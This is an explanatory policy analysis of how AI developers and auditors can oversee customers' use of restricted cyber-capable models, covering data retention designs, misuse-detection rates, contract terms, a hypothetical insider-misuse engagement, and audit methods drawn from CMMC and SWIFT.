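On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to catch misuse across several sessions while keeping zero data retention. The customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns in it. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to take action against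 the account. Its staff do not get the content unless the customer shares it, for instance to appeal. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September, and by late November the system appeared in its guide for developers. The guide also sets out exceptions. For particular customers and models, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention and use one of two substitutes:

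- Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content on its own infrastructure in encrypted form, and no human reviews it unless the law requires that.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

An organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber therefore shouldn't assume it will have zero data retention. OpenAI gives affected customers written notice before either change. This is fair to the customer, but it would also warn an insider if the insider were the administrator who receives the notice.

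| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or, for some cloud customers, with the cloud provider | The customer's own cloud storage | Storage that the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer | The customer, under the design OpenAI previewed in August |
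| What the developer gets | Prompts, responses and automated flags | An alert and metadata | The category and severity of an alert | The category and severity of an alert |
| Can the developer's staff read the content? | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review | No, unless the customer shares it | No, unless the law requires it |
| What the customer can withhold | Contracts, users' identities, later use of the output | The same, plus the content and the findings of its own review | The same, plus the content | Contracts, users' identities, later use of the output |
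| Status in late November 2026 | In force since June 9 | Public beta for eligible organisations | Available with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI can require it for particular customers and models |

A customer that holds the storage and the keys could presumably delete the data or cut off the scanner. The developer would probably notice that the scans had stopped, and could suspend the account. Neither company says in its announcement what it would do in that case.

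### Buying access through a cloud company

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the 30-day rule still applies, but all the data, including what is retained, stays in Amazon's or Google's systems. Amazon and Google also operate the EFS safeguards for these customers. With Claude Platform on AWS, unlike Bedrock, Anthropic itself handles the retained data. Customers on Microsoft Foundry have to turn retention on for a whole Azure subscription, and EFS isn't available there yet.

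When access runs through a cloud platform, oversight also depends on the cloud provider. If an analyst uses Mythos through Bedrock, Anthropic approves the analyst's employer, but Amazon holds the prompts and runs the checks for misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Glasswing partners. If Amazon's own security staff use the model through Bedrock, Amazon employs the users, stores the record and operates the monitoring.

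For OpenAI's models on Azure, zero data retention covers every request to the part of the account Microsoft has approved for it. According to Microsoft's support answer *enable zero data retention*, this affects only the platform's storage, not the customer's own application logs, prompt traces and chat histories. An employer can therefore keep a full record of what its analysts asked even if OpenAI and Microsoft keep nothing, and it needs to protect that record.

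### A thousand false alarms

Even a developer that could read every session would struggle to find misuse, because misuse is rare. Suppose approved organisations run 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of which involve misuse. A detector catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest sessions. On average, it flags 9.5 sessions involving misuse and about 1,000 honest ones, so less than 1% of its flags are correct. At half an hour per flagged session, staff would need about 500 hours to find nine or ten cases of misuse.

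These numbers are invented, but a real detector might well do worse, because honest sessions in these programmes consist largely of people writing exploits and breaking into systems with permission. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest session in 105,000.

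Linking sessions from the same account makes repeated misuse by one person much easier to detect. Suppose the million sessions come from 20,000 accounts with 50 sessions each, and one account is responsible for all ten bad ones. That account would get about 9.5 flags, while each of the others would average 0.05. If false alarms were independent of each other, the expected number of other accounts with three or more flags would be less than one. A reviewer who started with the most-flagged accounts would find the misused one almost at once.

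The sessions aren't independent, however, because an analyst whose job is to write exploits will trigger the detector week after week for the same reason. And if ten different people each ran one of the ten sessions, linking sessions by account doesn't help.

The limited signals in the new systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. An alert for serious offensive cyber activity would be surprising from a bank's marketing department, but one from a penetration-testing firm may describe work the developer approved the firm to do. OpenAI's staff would have only the category and severity to judge by.

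### What authorisation records would add

The missing information is in the customer's files, which should include, for each job, the client's letter, the systems and dates it covers, and the names of the assigned analysts. Suppose software compares every flagged session with these records, and 98% of the 1,000 honest sessions match a job, leaving 20. If seven of the 9.5 bad sessions match no job, reviewers have 27 sessions to examine instead of roughly 1,000, and about a quarter of those 27 are misuse.

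The other 2.5 bad sessions now look authorised. In these, an analyst might have copied far more patient records than the clinic had allowed, or added a stranger's server to the list of targets. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on the quality of the records.

It also matters who makes the comparison. If the developer does, the firm has to disclose its clients' names and the dates of their tests, which its contracts may forbid. If the firm does, it can keep those details private, but the developer has to trust its answer. EFS at least suits the second arrangement, because its alerts go to the organisation that has the letters. In the clinic case, the firm could quickly check its own records for information that Anthropic's reviewers might not find in an hour of studying the session.

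### The case against keeping logs

Approved organisations have good reasons to object to a developer logging their prompts, which may contain unpatched flaws, working exploits, clients' network plans and passwords found during a test. Most findings in a log of the last 30 days would still be within the usual 90 days for a fix, so a thief would have little old material to sort through.

A central log would also combine the work of many organisations, so someone with broad access to it might reach the findings of 200 partners rather than those of a single security firm. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April began with an employee of an Anthropic contractor, which shows that developers face insider risk too. The tamper-proof log of reviewers' access is a sensible answer, but it might miss an engineer or intruder who got into the storage without using the official route.

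Other industries have had similar trouble. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August after dozens of cases of police abuse, according to The Next Web.

Some objections are more about who reads the data than where it is stored. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain information, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to see it. European customers may find it hard to justify a supplier's log under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because data retention would have exposed them.

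Courts can demand stored data too. In the New York Times's copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. By early September, neither company had said whether a litigant could use a case against the developer to obtain logs in a customer's own storage.

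These arguments are strong against one large store that a developer's employees can open, and weaker against automated scans of data that stays with the customer, which is roughly the approach both companies have adopted. But the DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes between what a company's employees can see and what its systems can see. Software has to decrypt and read a conversation to scan it, so the customer has to trust the software, including every later update, to send out only the alert.

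OpenAI is testing a stricter design, private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. Any misuse checks would have to run inside the same sealed environment. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of designs that combine privacy with safety checks.

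### Has anyone tested these systems?

Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, but that is the company's own description. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing. As customers, they had more reason to check whether their data stayed private than to find out how much misuse the scanner missed.

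The announcements of the two systems contain neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so there are no published figures to replace the invented 95% and 0.1%. A customer could run a drill as a rough test. With the developer's agreement, a trusted employee would split a mock attack on the firm's own practice server across several sessions and two accounts, and the firm would wait to see whether an alert arrived. One drill would provide little information about the detection rate, but if no alert came, the firm would know not to rely on the developer to notice a similar attack by one of its analysts.

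## What does unverified internal oversight mean in practice?

When a developer can't see how a customer uses a restricted tool, it has to rely on the customer's promises. For OpenAI's programme, most of these promises are in the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, a supplement to the company's general business contract. OpenAI included the addendum in its early August 2026 application form, just before it split the programme into Blue and Red. It has since renamed the form and may have changed the terms. Its November overview of Daybreak keeps several of the same rules, including that customers may use the tools only internally and only on authorised targets.

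### What the customer promises

The customer warrants that its application is "true and correct in all respects" and agrees to tell OpenAI about material changes. The employee who signs vouches only for what they know, so an honest mistake would put the company in breach of contract without breaking the employee's own promise. OpenAI also checks the signer's government ID, which confirms who signed but not whether the application is accurate.

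The application's four parts cover the organisation, its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use of the tool. Unless OpenAI asks about supervision in the part on planned use, a firm could answer every question truthfully even if nobody reviews its analysts' work.

The addendum allows only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". It bans credential theft, malware and other abuse, but permits malware analysis and penetration testing as long as nobody targets a live system without authorisation. The customer doesn't have to get that authorisation in writing, keep a record of it or show it to OpenAI.

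The addendum limits access to personnel with a "valid need" and forbids the customer to share its approved keys and user IDs with third parties. The customer also needs OpenAI's written consent before selling or sharing the tool's capabilities. The addendum defines neither "valid need" nor "personnel". A freelancer who works in the customer's office three days a week could be personnel or a third party, and in practice the customer decides which.

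The customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it learns of, or "reasonably suspects", unauthorised use. Unauthorised use includes approved employees using the tool for an unapproved purpose, so the requirement applies to malicious insiders. But the customer doesn't have to look for misuse, and a firm that never reviews its sessions will have very few suspicions to report.

OpenAI can respond in any way it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion". It can suspend or end access without a refund, or demand "additional documentation or assurances" before the customer continues. That wording is broad enough to cover session logs, clients' letters of permission or an independent auditor's report, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to asking any customer for them.

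Finally, the customer must indemnify OpenAI, so if an analyst breaks the addendum's rules and a victim makes OpenAI pay, the customer covers the bill. The general contract caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the addendum removes all limits on the customer's liability. This matters mainly for claims over OpenAI's own losses, because the cap never applied to indemnities. For example, if a firm that pays $200,000 a year lies on its application, OpenAI could try to recover more than that.

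### Who may audit whom

Neither the addendum nor the general contract, at least in the version OpenAI used from May 2025, provides for routine inspections or outside audits of customers. The general contract does let customers request a copy of an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security once a year. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* also lets them inspect how OpenAI handles personal data, at their own expense, where data protection law requires it. OpenAI has no matching right in these documents to check how a customer such as a bank supervises its analysts.

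A newer version of the general contract could have changed this. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' contracts, dates that version January 1, 2026 on its page *OpenAI business terms*. The page's machine-written summary covers suspension and liability but mentions no right to inspect customers. However, ConductAtlas counts 127 provisions in the contract, and a short summary could easily leave one out.

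OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, add rules for particular products but none for Daybreak. The closest rule requires customers who use AI agents to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, limits and a review of what the agent did, but the customer judges what is appropriate.

According to the same terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read, share and remove users' content. They could use this access to review analysts' sessions, but a dishonest administrator might also remove their own sessions from the workspace. OpenAI could still have a copy in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

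OpenAI asks for much more evidence from its own subcontractors. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, from June 2026, apply to companies that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. These companies must:

- give OpenAI a list of everyone on the job 15 days before it starts, and update it within 24 hours of any change;
- remove access within one business day when someone leaves or changes role, and review all access at least every quarter;
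- keep security logs for at least a year, link privileged actions to a named person or an approved service account, and hand over relevant logs on request;
- report security incidents within 24 hours;
- get periodic independent assessments of their security, and let OpenAI or its auditor inspect their records and premises until a year after the contract ends.

Approved customers have a comparable duty to report incidents and a looser duty to keep their information up to date. The addendum has no equivalent of the deadline for removing leavers, the logging rules or the inspections.

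OpenAI can set stricter conditions for subcontractors because it pays them, and it has reason to do so because they handle confidential data that belongs to OpenAI or its clients. Customers pay OpenAI and mostly work with their own data. This explains only why OpenAI protects itself better against subcontractors. A testing firm with GPT-6 Cyber could probably do more harm to third parties than a consultant who helps a client set up ChatGPT.

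A similar comparison for Anthropic isn't possible from its announcements, which mention security requirements without listing them. The details may be in its contracts.

### Extra terms for government work

Organisations that OpenAI approves for government access agree to three more terms, listed in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian edition of the form. Only approved users may have access, and only for authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government system or government-validated infrastructure. The terms prohibit offensive operations. Contractors may use their access for the approved government work but not for their own corporate security, their products or other clients.

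A defence contractor with government and private clients therefore has to keep its work for the two groups separate. An analyst might be allowed to use the tool for a government agency but not for a bank. The requests could look the same to OpenAI, so it depends on the contractor to enforce the boundary.

OpenAI also has less leverage over some government customers. The addendum exempts public bodies from the indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to it. OpenAI's general contract for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, contains no customer indemnity. It also lets OpenAI suspend service only if the law requires it or there is a "security emergency", whereas ordinary customers can lose service for any breach. Misuse of a hacking tool would probably count as an emergency, since the ordinary contract defines the term to include any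 credible risk of harm, but a refusal to hand over logs might not. The addendum gives OpenAI broader powers than the government contract does, and it isn't clear which document would prevail.

### Six claims behind safe use

A customer's internal oversight works only if certain facts about the customer are true. The table lists six of them, with the checks OpenAI has publicly described.

| Claim | Who asserts it | What evidence would prove it | Who is known to check it |
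|---|---|---|---|
| The user list is current | The customer, which must report material changes to its application | Staff and project records, compared with assigned roles and working keys | OpenAI approves the users at the start; the customer keeps the list up to date |
| Leavers lose access | Nobody explicitly, though the "valid need" rule implies it | Leaving dates, compared with closed accounts and replaced keys | The customer; single sign-on, which Red requires, helps with logins but not with API keys |
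| Every target is authorised | The customer, by accepting the rules on use | Permission confirmed with each system's owner, compared with network traffic | The customer; OpenAI can question sessions that look suspicious |
| Logs are complete | Nobody, under the addendum | The developer's count of requests, compared with the customer's log | Nobody outside the customer |
| Someone independent of the users reviews the logs | Nobody, under the addendum; OpenAI's guide asks for a named reviewer for the first task | The reviewer's notes, place in the organisation and record of questioned sessions | Nobody outside the customer |
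| The customer reports incidents | The customer, which promises immediate notice | Its incident records and complaints from outsiders, compared with its notices to OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring may reveal some unreported cases |

The addendum doesn't ask the customer to promise complete logs or independent review, let alone show that it has them. Even self-certification would be an improvement, because a director who had to sign a statement that both were in place might at least ask whether it was true.

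The last column covers only what is public. OpenAI may check more than it has announced, and its contracts allow this. Large customers can sign their own enterprise agreements, which replace the general contract and could include inspection rights. OpenAI also requires applicants to be willing to answer questions after they get access, so it could be privately asking some of them for logs every month.

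The evidence therefore suggests that no routine outside check of customers' oversight has been made public, though a private one may still exist. A private check would still catch misuse, but a hospital choosing between two testing firms couldn't use it to find out which had passed. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without naming customers by publishing how many it asked for evidence in the past year and how many failed to provide it.

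### One engagement, seven false statements

The hypothetical firm with 40 analysts sells tests to clients, which OpenAI doesn't count as internal use. This example therefore assumes that the firm has joined the partner programme and that its partner contract repeats the addendum's promises. A ferry company hires the firm to test a ticketing website and an office network. At each step below, someone makes a false statement that nobody is likely to notice.

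1. *The client contract.* The ferry company's IT manager signs a list of network addresses and states that the company controls all of them. The list is two years old, and a dental practice now uses some of the addresses. Nobody asks the practice for permission.
2. *The staffing record.* The firm assigns two approved analysts. One falls ill, and a freelancer takes over using her login. The project record still names the sick analyst, and OpenAI sees an approved user.
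3. *The target list.* The other analyst is in a dispute with his former landlord and adds the landlord's server to the list of systems he gives the model. The model treats the server as authorised. The ferry company never sees this version of the list.
4. *The log.* The analyst runs three of the job's 64 sessions from a rented server that isn't connected to the firm's logging system. The firm's log gives the total as 61. OpenAI's records would show 64, but nobody compares the two.
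5. *The review.* A manager whose bonus depends on finishing the job on time marks all 61 sessions as reviewed. This takes her ten minutes.
6. *The complaint.* The dental practice's IT supplier emails the firm about a strange scan. The firm blames a technical fault and closes the matter. By now it probably has a duty to notify OpenAI, but the supplier doesn't know that the firm used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI doesn't know about the complaint.
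7. *The deletion certificate.* The contract requires the firm to delete its findings 30 days after the final report, and the manager certifies that it has. A nightly backup still contains a working exploit for the ticketing website.

Only some of these statements are lies. The IT manager believed the old list, and the manager may have forgotten the backup. The firm's director might know none of this and could sincerely confirm that the original application is still accurate, because it describes the firm and its planned work, and neither has changed.

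Several of the problems would be easy to find. If OpenAI told the firm's director how many sessions it had recorded, the director would see at once that three were missing. The ferry company could have spotted the landlord's server in a minute if the firm had sent it the final target list. Looking up who was using the addresses might have revealed the dental practice. The deletion certificate is much harder to check, because even a careful auditor can't search everywhere someone might have saved a file.

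### Should the firm report itself?

Suppose the director later discovers what the analyst did to the landlord's server. The addendum requires the firm to tell OpenAI immediately. But OpenAI could then suspend the firm's access, and the victim might learn whom to sue.

Some invented figures show how the director might weigh this up. If the firm reports the attack, it expects to pay $2 million in damages and lose $500,000 of work during a suspension, for a total of $2.5 million. If it conceals the attack and someone finds out, it pays the same damages and loses $3 million of work because OpenAI ends its access and clients leave, for a total of $5 million. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. Concealment therefore has the lower expected financial cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

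The indemnity gives the firm a strong reason to prevent misuse, and it makes concealment expensive if someone discovers it. But the firm owes the money whether or not it reports the misuse, so it also has a reason to hope the victim never finds out who was responsible.

The threat is even weaker for a small firm. A firm with only $2 million in assets goes bankrupt whether it reports the attack or someone else discovers it, so it saves nothing by reporting, even if discovery is almost certain. Its directors might still report out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but the unlimited liability gives them no reason to.

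Suppose instead that the analyst entered the server but did no damage. Reporting would cost the firm $500,000 in lost work, and discovered concealment would cost $3 million, so concealment pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 17%. If OpenAI promised not to suspend firms that report quickly and cooperate, reporting would cost nothing and the firm would have no financial reason to hide the incident. The same promise would help much less in the $2 million case, lowering the threshold only from 50% to 40%. Leniency would therefore be most useful for near misses, from which a firm can also learn how its controls fail before anyone gets hurt.

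OpenAI's general contract, in its May 2025 version, gives customers limited protection against losing the whole service. OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend only the user who broke the rules. If OpenAI suspends the whole service, it promises reasonable efforts to restore access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem. But the addendum lets OpenAI go further at its own discretion and doesn't promise leniency to customers who report themselves.

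The director may also never get to make the decision. The first person to notice the landlord's server could be the manager who approved 61 sessions in ten minutes, and speaking up would put her job at risk.

### The case for contracts, monitoring and suspension

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* argues that no system could be guaranteed to stop all misuse without severely harming defensive work, so OpenAI combines several imperfect layers of protection. TechRadar quotes OpenAI's admission that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". OpenAI accepts these risks because it thinks attackers will soon have similar tools. In August, it described a "narrowing window" for defenders to prepare.

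On this view, requiring an audit before access could do more harm than good. A hospital that waits six months for an auditor could leave flaws unpatched during that time, and auditors would see client secrets that the hospital or its testers have promised to protect. Approved organisations are also easier to deter than anonymous criminals because OpenAI knows who they are, can sue them and can cut them off within minutes. A large bank would probably take stolen exploits seriously without an inspector because its reputation is at stake.

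This argument is good for organisations that would suffer from misuse and know it, but weaker for a small firm with few assets or an analyst whose interests conflict with the employer's. The layers also depend on each other more than OpenAI's description suggests. Suspension and the indemnity begin only after someone has noticed the misuse. If OpenAI's monitoring can't distinguish the landlord's server from a client's, and the firm doesn't look, neither takes effect.

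OpenAI also argues that its controls grow with the risk, and its April action plan describes tiers of access based on trust, mission need and defensive impact. The Next Web objected in August that the company's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is but not "who gets the keys". OpenAI has since tightened access to GPT-6 Cyber with the separate approval and network restrictions described earlier, and customers can use the model only after their security set-up has been verified. But the analyst in the ferry engagement had an approved account and would have passed all of these checks if he had connected from the firm's own network.

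## What could independent audits establish?

An independent auditor could check the promises approved organisations make about their own staff. US defence contracting and international bank payments both began with self-certification and later added independent assessments, although the Pentagon suspended its independent assessments in July 2026.

### Why the Pentagon wanted outside assessors

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material, such as technical drawings, that isn't secret enough to classify. Since 2016 these companies have had to meet 110 security requirements, but for years the department seldom checked whether they did.

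The Secretary of Defense asked for an audit after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*. The department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) selected 26 contractors but could evaluate the contracts of only nine. DoD OIG (2019) reported deficiencies at all nine, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and poor protection of files on removable drives.

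Nine companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate for 200,000 contractors. But if half of all contractors had such problems, the chance that nine picked at random would all have them is only about 1 in 500. In a later audit, DoD OIG found four contractors that had not disabled inactive accounts and five that had no automated controls on removable drives. It blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified compliance.

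A company's score for its own cybersecurity can also be badly wrong. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP later agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. This is one extreme example, but the Department of Defense had no way of telling this 104 from an accurate one.

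The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check such claims. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes three levels. At Level 1, companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, companies with sensitive defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor to check all 110 requirements every three years, and they confirm each year that they still comply. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government staff do the assessment.

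The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, admits that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" that a practice assessment and the official one later provided. It explains that IT staff have a conflict of interest, because any gap they report may look to their bosses like their own failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its explanation is plausible. The same conflict would apply equally to a security manager who reviews their own team's sessions.

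### The suspension of CMMC

Phase II of CMMC, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessments for many contracts. The Department of War suspended it on July 13 and set up a task force to reform the programme. The department's memorandum cited "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that contracts may require only self-assessments during the suspension, though the government still carries out some assessments itself.

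More than half of over 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. A notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy shows that the department had also asked contractors about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities". The task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

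The department cited cost and speed as reasons for the suspension and did not claim that self-assessments had become accurate. In November, the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege a breach, and the alleged conduct began in 2018.

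CMMC was also short of assessors. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment companies, so each would have needed to assess about 870 contractors per three-year cycle. GAO found that the department had not assessed the risk of a shortage. About 2,000 contractors obtained a Level 2 certificate between early 2025 and August 2026. At that pace, certifying 80,000 would take around 60 years, but the pace was rising, and The Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028.

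Outside assessments found problems that companies had missed. In a vendor's survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, only 63% of contractors passed a third-party review at the first attempt, and those that failed had probably prepared for it. But none of these figures shows whether certified contractors lose less data than uncertified ones, which is the result the department wanted.

### SWIFT's customers

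SWIFT runs the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment orders. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's systems sent false orders through its SWIFT connection and stole $81 million. They did this without attacking SWIFT's own network, much as a criminal could use an analyst's stolen account without attacking OpenAI.

SWIFT responded with a set of mandatory security controls, and customers had to declare by the end of 2017 whether they met them. A bank could still submit its declaration without an independent check. From 2021, SWIFT required an independent assessment to support each yearly declaration, with the stated aim of making the declarations more accurate and consistent. The assessor can be an outside company or a department of the bank, such as internal audit, that doesn't run the controls it examines.

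The internal option made the requirement affordable for thousands of banks, but it also made the assessments somewhat less independent. It's harder to know how much accuracy improved. SWIFT's published figures have mostly counted the customers that completed a declaration, and even if 95% completed one, any number of their answers could be wrong. To measure the improvement, SWIFT would have to compare the errors assessors found in 2021 with those in earlier declarations.

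### Auditing the firm with 40 analysts

CMMC and SWIFT assessors check whether an organisation protects its own systems and data. An auditor of trusted access would also have to find out what the organisation's staff do to other people's systems. At the hypothetical firm, where 12 of the 40 analysts can use the restricted tool, an audit could have six steps.

The auditor first exports the list of users, with their roles, projects and keys, from the developer's administration page and compares it with payroll, contractor and leave records. With only 12 users, the auditor can check every account. The firm fails if an account has no current owner with a reason to use it, if nobody can say who used a shared key, or if sessions ran while the account's owner was on leave. In the ferry engagement, the leave check would show that someone had used the sick analyst's login.

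The auditor draws a random sample of sessions from the developer's list, because the firm's log may leave some out, and asks for the written authorisation behind each one. For each session, the auditor checks the date and the addresses the tool contacted against the client's letter. The auditor also phones some of the clients on independently obtained numbers, since an analyst could forge a letter. A session fails if the letter is missing, was signed after the session, or doesn't list every address the tool contacted. For research on a downloaded program, the equivalent evidence is an approval that names the program.

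A session can also match the letter exactly even when the client's own list is wrong, as happened with the dental practice in the ferry engagement. The auditor therefore has to look up who controls a few of the addresses.

To test whether a firm removes access on time, an auditor compares the last day in the role of everyone who left or changed teams during the year with the time their access ended. The records may be wrong, so the auditor also tries an old key or login, with the firm's permission, to see whether it still works. OpenAI's one-business-day rule for its subcontractors would be a reasonable deadline, and the firm fails if any credential works after that.

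The fourth step is to compare the firm's log with the developer's, session by session. This needs only times, accounts and counts, so the developer doesn't have to reveal any prompts, and it may be possible even under zero data retention. Any difference the firm can't explain is a failure. In the ferry engagement, OpenAI's log would show 64 sessions and the firm's only 61, which would expose the rented server. The auditor can also check when the reviewer approved each session. If all 61 approvals came within ten minutes, the reviewer spent less than ten seconds on each, on average.

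A misuse drill tests whether the firm notices misuse while it is happening. The auditor sets up a practice server that appears on no client's list, and a trusted employee attacks it with the restricted tool. The developer and the firm's director know about the drill, but the reviewers don't. The firm fails if the attack gets through its network controls and nobody questions it within, say, two working days. If someone notices the attack but doesn't report it, that is a different and possibly worse kind of failure. The auditor should also try to connect from the AI agent's machine to an unlisted address. This simple test would probably have revealed the open internet connection in the Irregular cases.

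One successful drill is weak evidence that a firm reliably detects misuse. A firm that notices only half of all misuse would pass a single drill half the time, but five independent drills only about 3% of the time.

Finally, the auditor inspects how the firm stores its findings. The evidence includes the permission lists for the bug tracker and shared folders, the record of who opened which finding, and the settings for removable drives. The auditor also searches the backups for several exploits that the firm has certified as deleted. The firm fails if people can open exploits they don't need, if it doesn't record access, or if a backup still contains one of the deleted exploits. This inspection can't find a copy that someone has already taken home, but at the exploit maker Trenchant it could have shown that one manager was able to copy the most valuable files without anyone else's involvement.

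### How many sessions should the auditor check?

If a share *p* of sessions lack authorisation and the auditor checks *n* sessions at random, the chance that all *n* are authorised is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one unauthorised session is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Share of sessions without authorisation | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Work at half an hour per session |
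|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

An auditor could do 150 hours of work in about a month. The last row would take one person about eight years.

The formula assumes a very large number of sessions. If each of the firm's 288 yearly jobs took 64 sessions, as the ferry job did, the firm would have 18,432 sessions a year. If one session in 10,000 were unauthorised, there would be about two a year, and the auditor would have to check more than three-quarters of all sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

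A clean result is also easy to misread. If all 299 sampled sessions have a valid letter, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the firm's sessions lack one. But 1% of 18,432 sessions is about 180, so the firm could pass even if dozens of its sessions were attacks on strangers' servers.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every unauthorised session in the sample. If good forgeries cause the auditor to miss half of them, the auditor needs to sample 598 sessions instead of 299 to detect a 1% rate.

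Suppose the analyst attacked his former landlord's server in the three sessions that he kept out of the firm's log. A random sample of 299 sessions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing the logs would find all three, because a computer can easily check every session. The auditor should therefore use complete comparisons wherever the records allow and save sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether a letter covers a particular attack.

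Auditors can improve their chances of finding misuse by reviewing suspicious sessions, such as those late at night or in an analyst's last weeks at the firm, in addition to a random sample. This helps only if the misuse looks unusual, and auditors can estimate the overall rate of misuse only from the random sample.

Repeated misuse is easier to find than a single act. If an analyst ran 50 unauthorised sessions spread over the year, a random sample of 299 sessions would have about a 56% chance of including at least one of them, which might deter some people. But an employee who copies a folder of exploits onto a drive once doesn't create any suspicious session.

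Audits are good at finding poor practice, such as missing letters, forgotten accounts, incomplete logs and reviewers who don't do their reviews. They will usually miss rare, deliberate misuse, especially by someone who knows what the auditor checks. Finding poor practice still makes deliberate misuse harder, since an insider can exploit a forgotten account or an unrecorded machine.

### What existing standards cover

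Many approved organisations already undergo some kind of security assessment. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a similar management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. CISA's insider threat guide and Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* offer voluntary guidance.

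| Standard or guide | Who examines the organisation | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm; a Type 2 report tests controls over several months | Tests of access rights, monitoring and, optionally, confidentiality | The company describes its own controls, so it may leave out clients' letters |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body, usually with yearly visits in a three-year cycle | Management of security risks, including access, logging and leavers | The company sets the scope, which might exclude its testing team |
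| ISO 42001 | A certification body | Policies, responsibilities and impact assessments for AI | Whether a particular target was authorised |
| CMMC Level 2 | An outside assessor every three years, a requirement now suspended | Checks of 110 requirements for protecting government information | What staff do to other people's systems |
| CISA's guide | Nobody | Advice on recognising and managing people who may become a threat | Tests with a pass or fail result |
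| Carnegie Mellon's guide | Nobody | 22 practices, such as separating duties and closing leavers' accounts | Tests with a pass or fail result |

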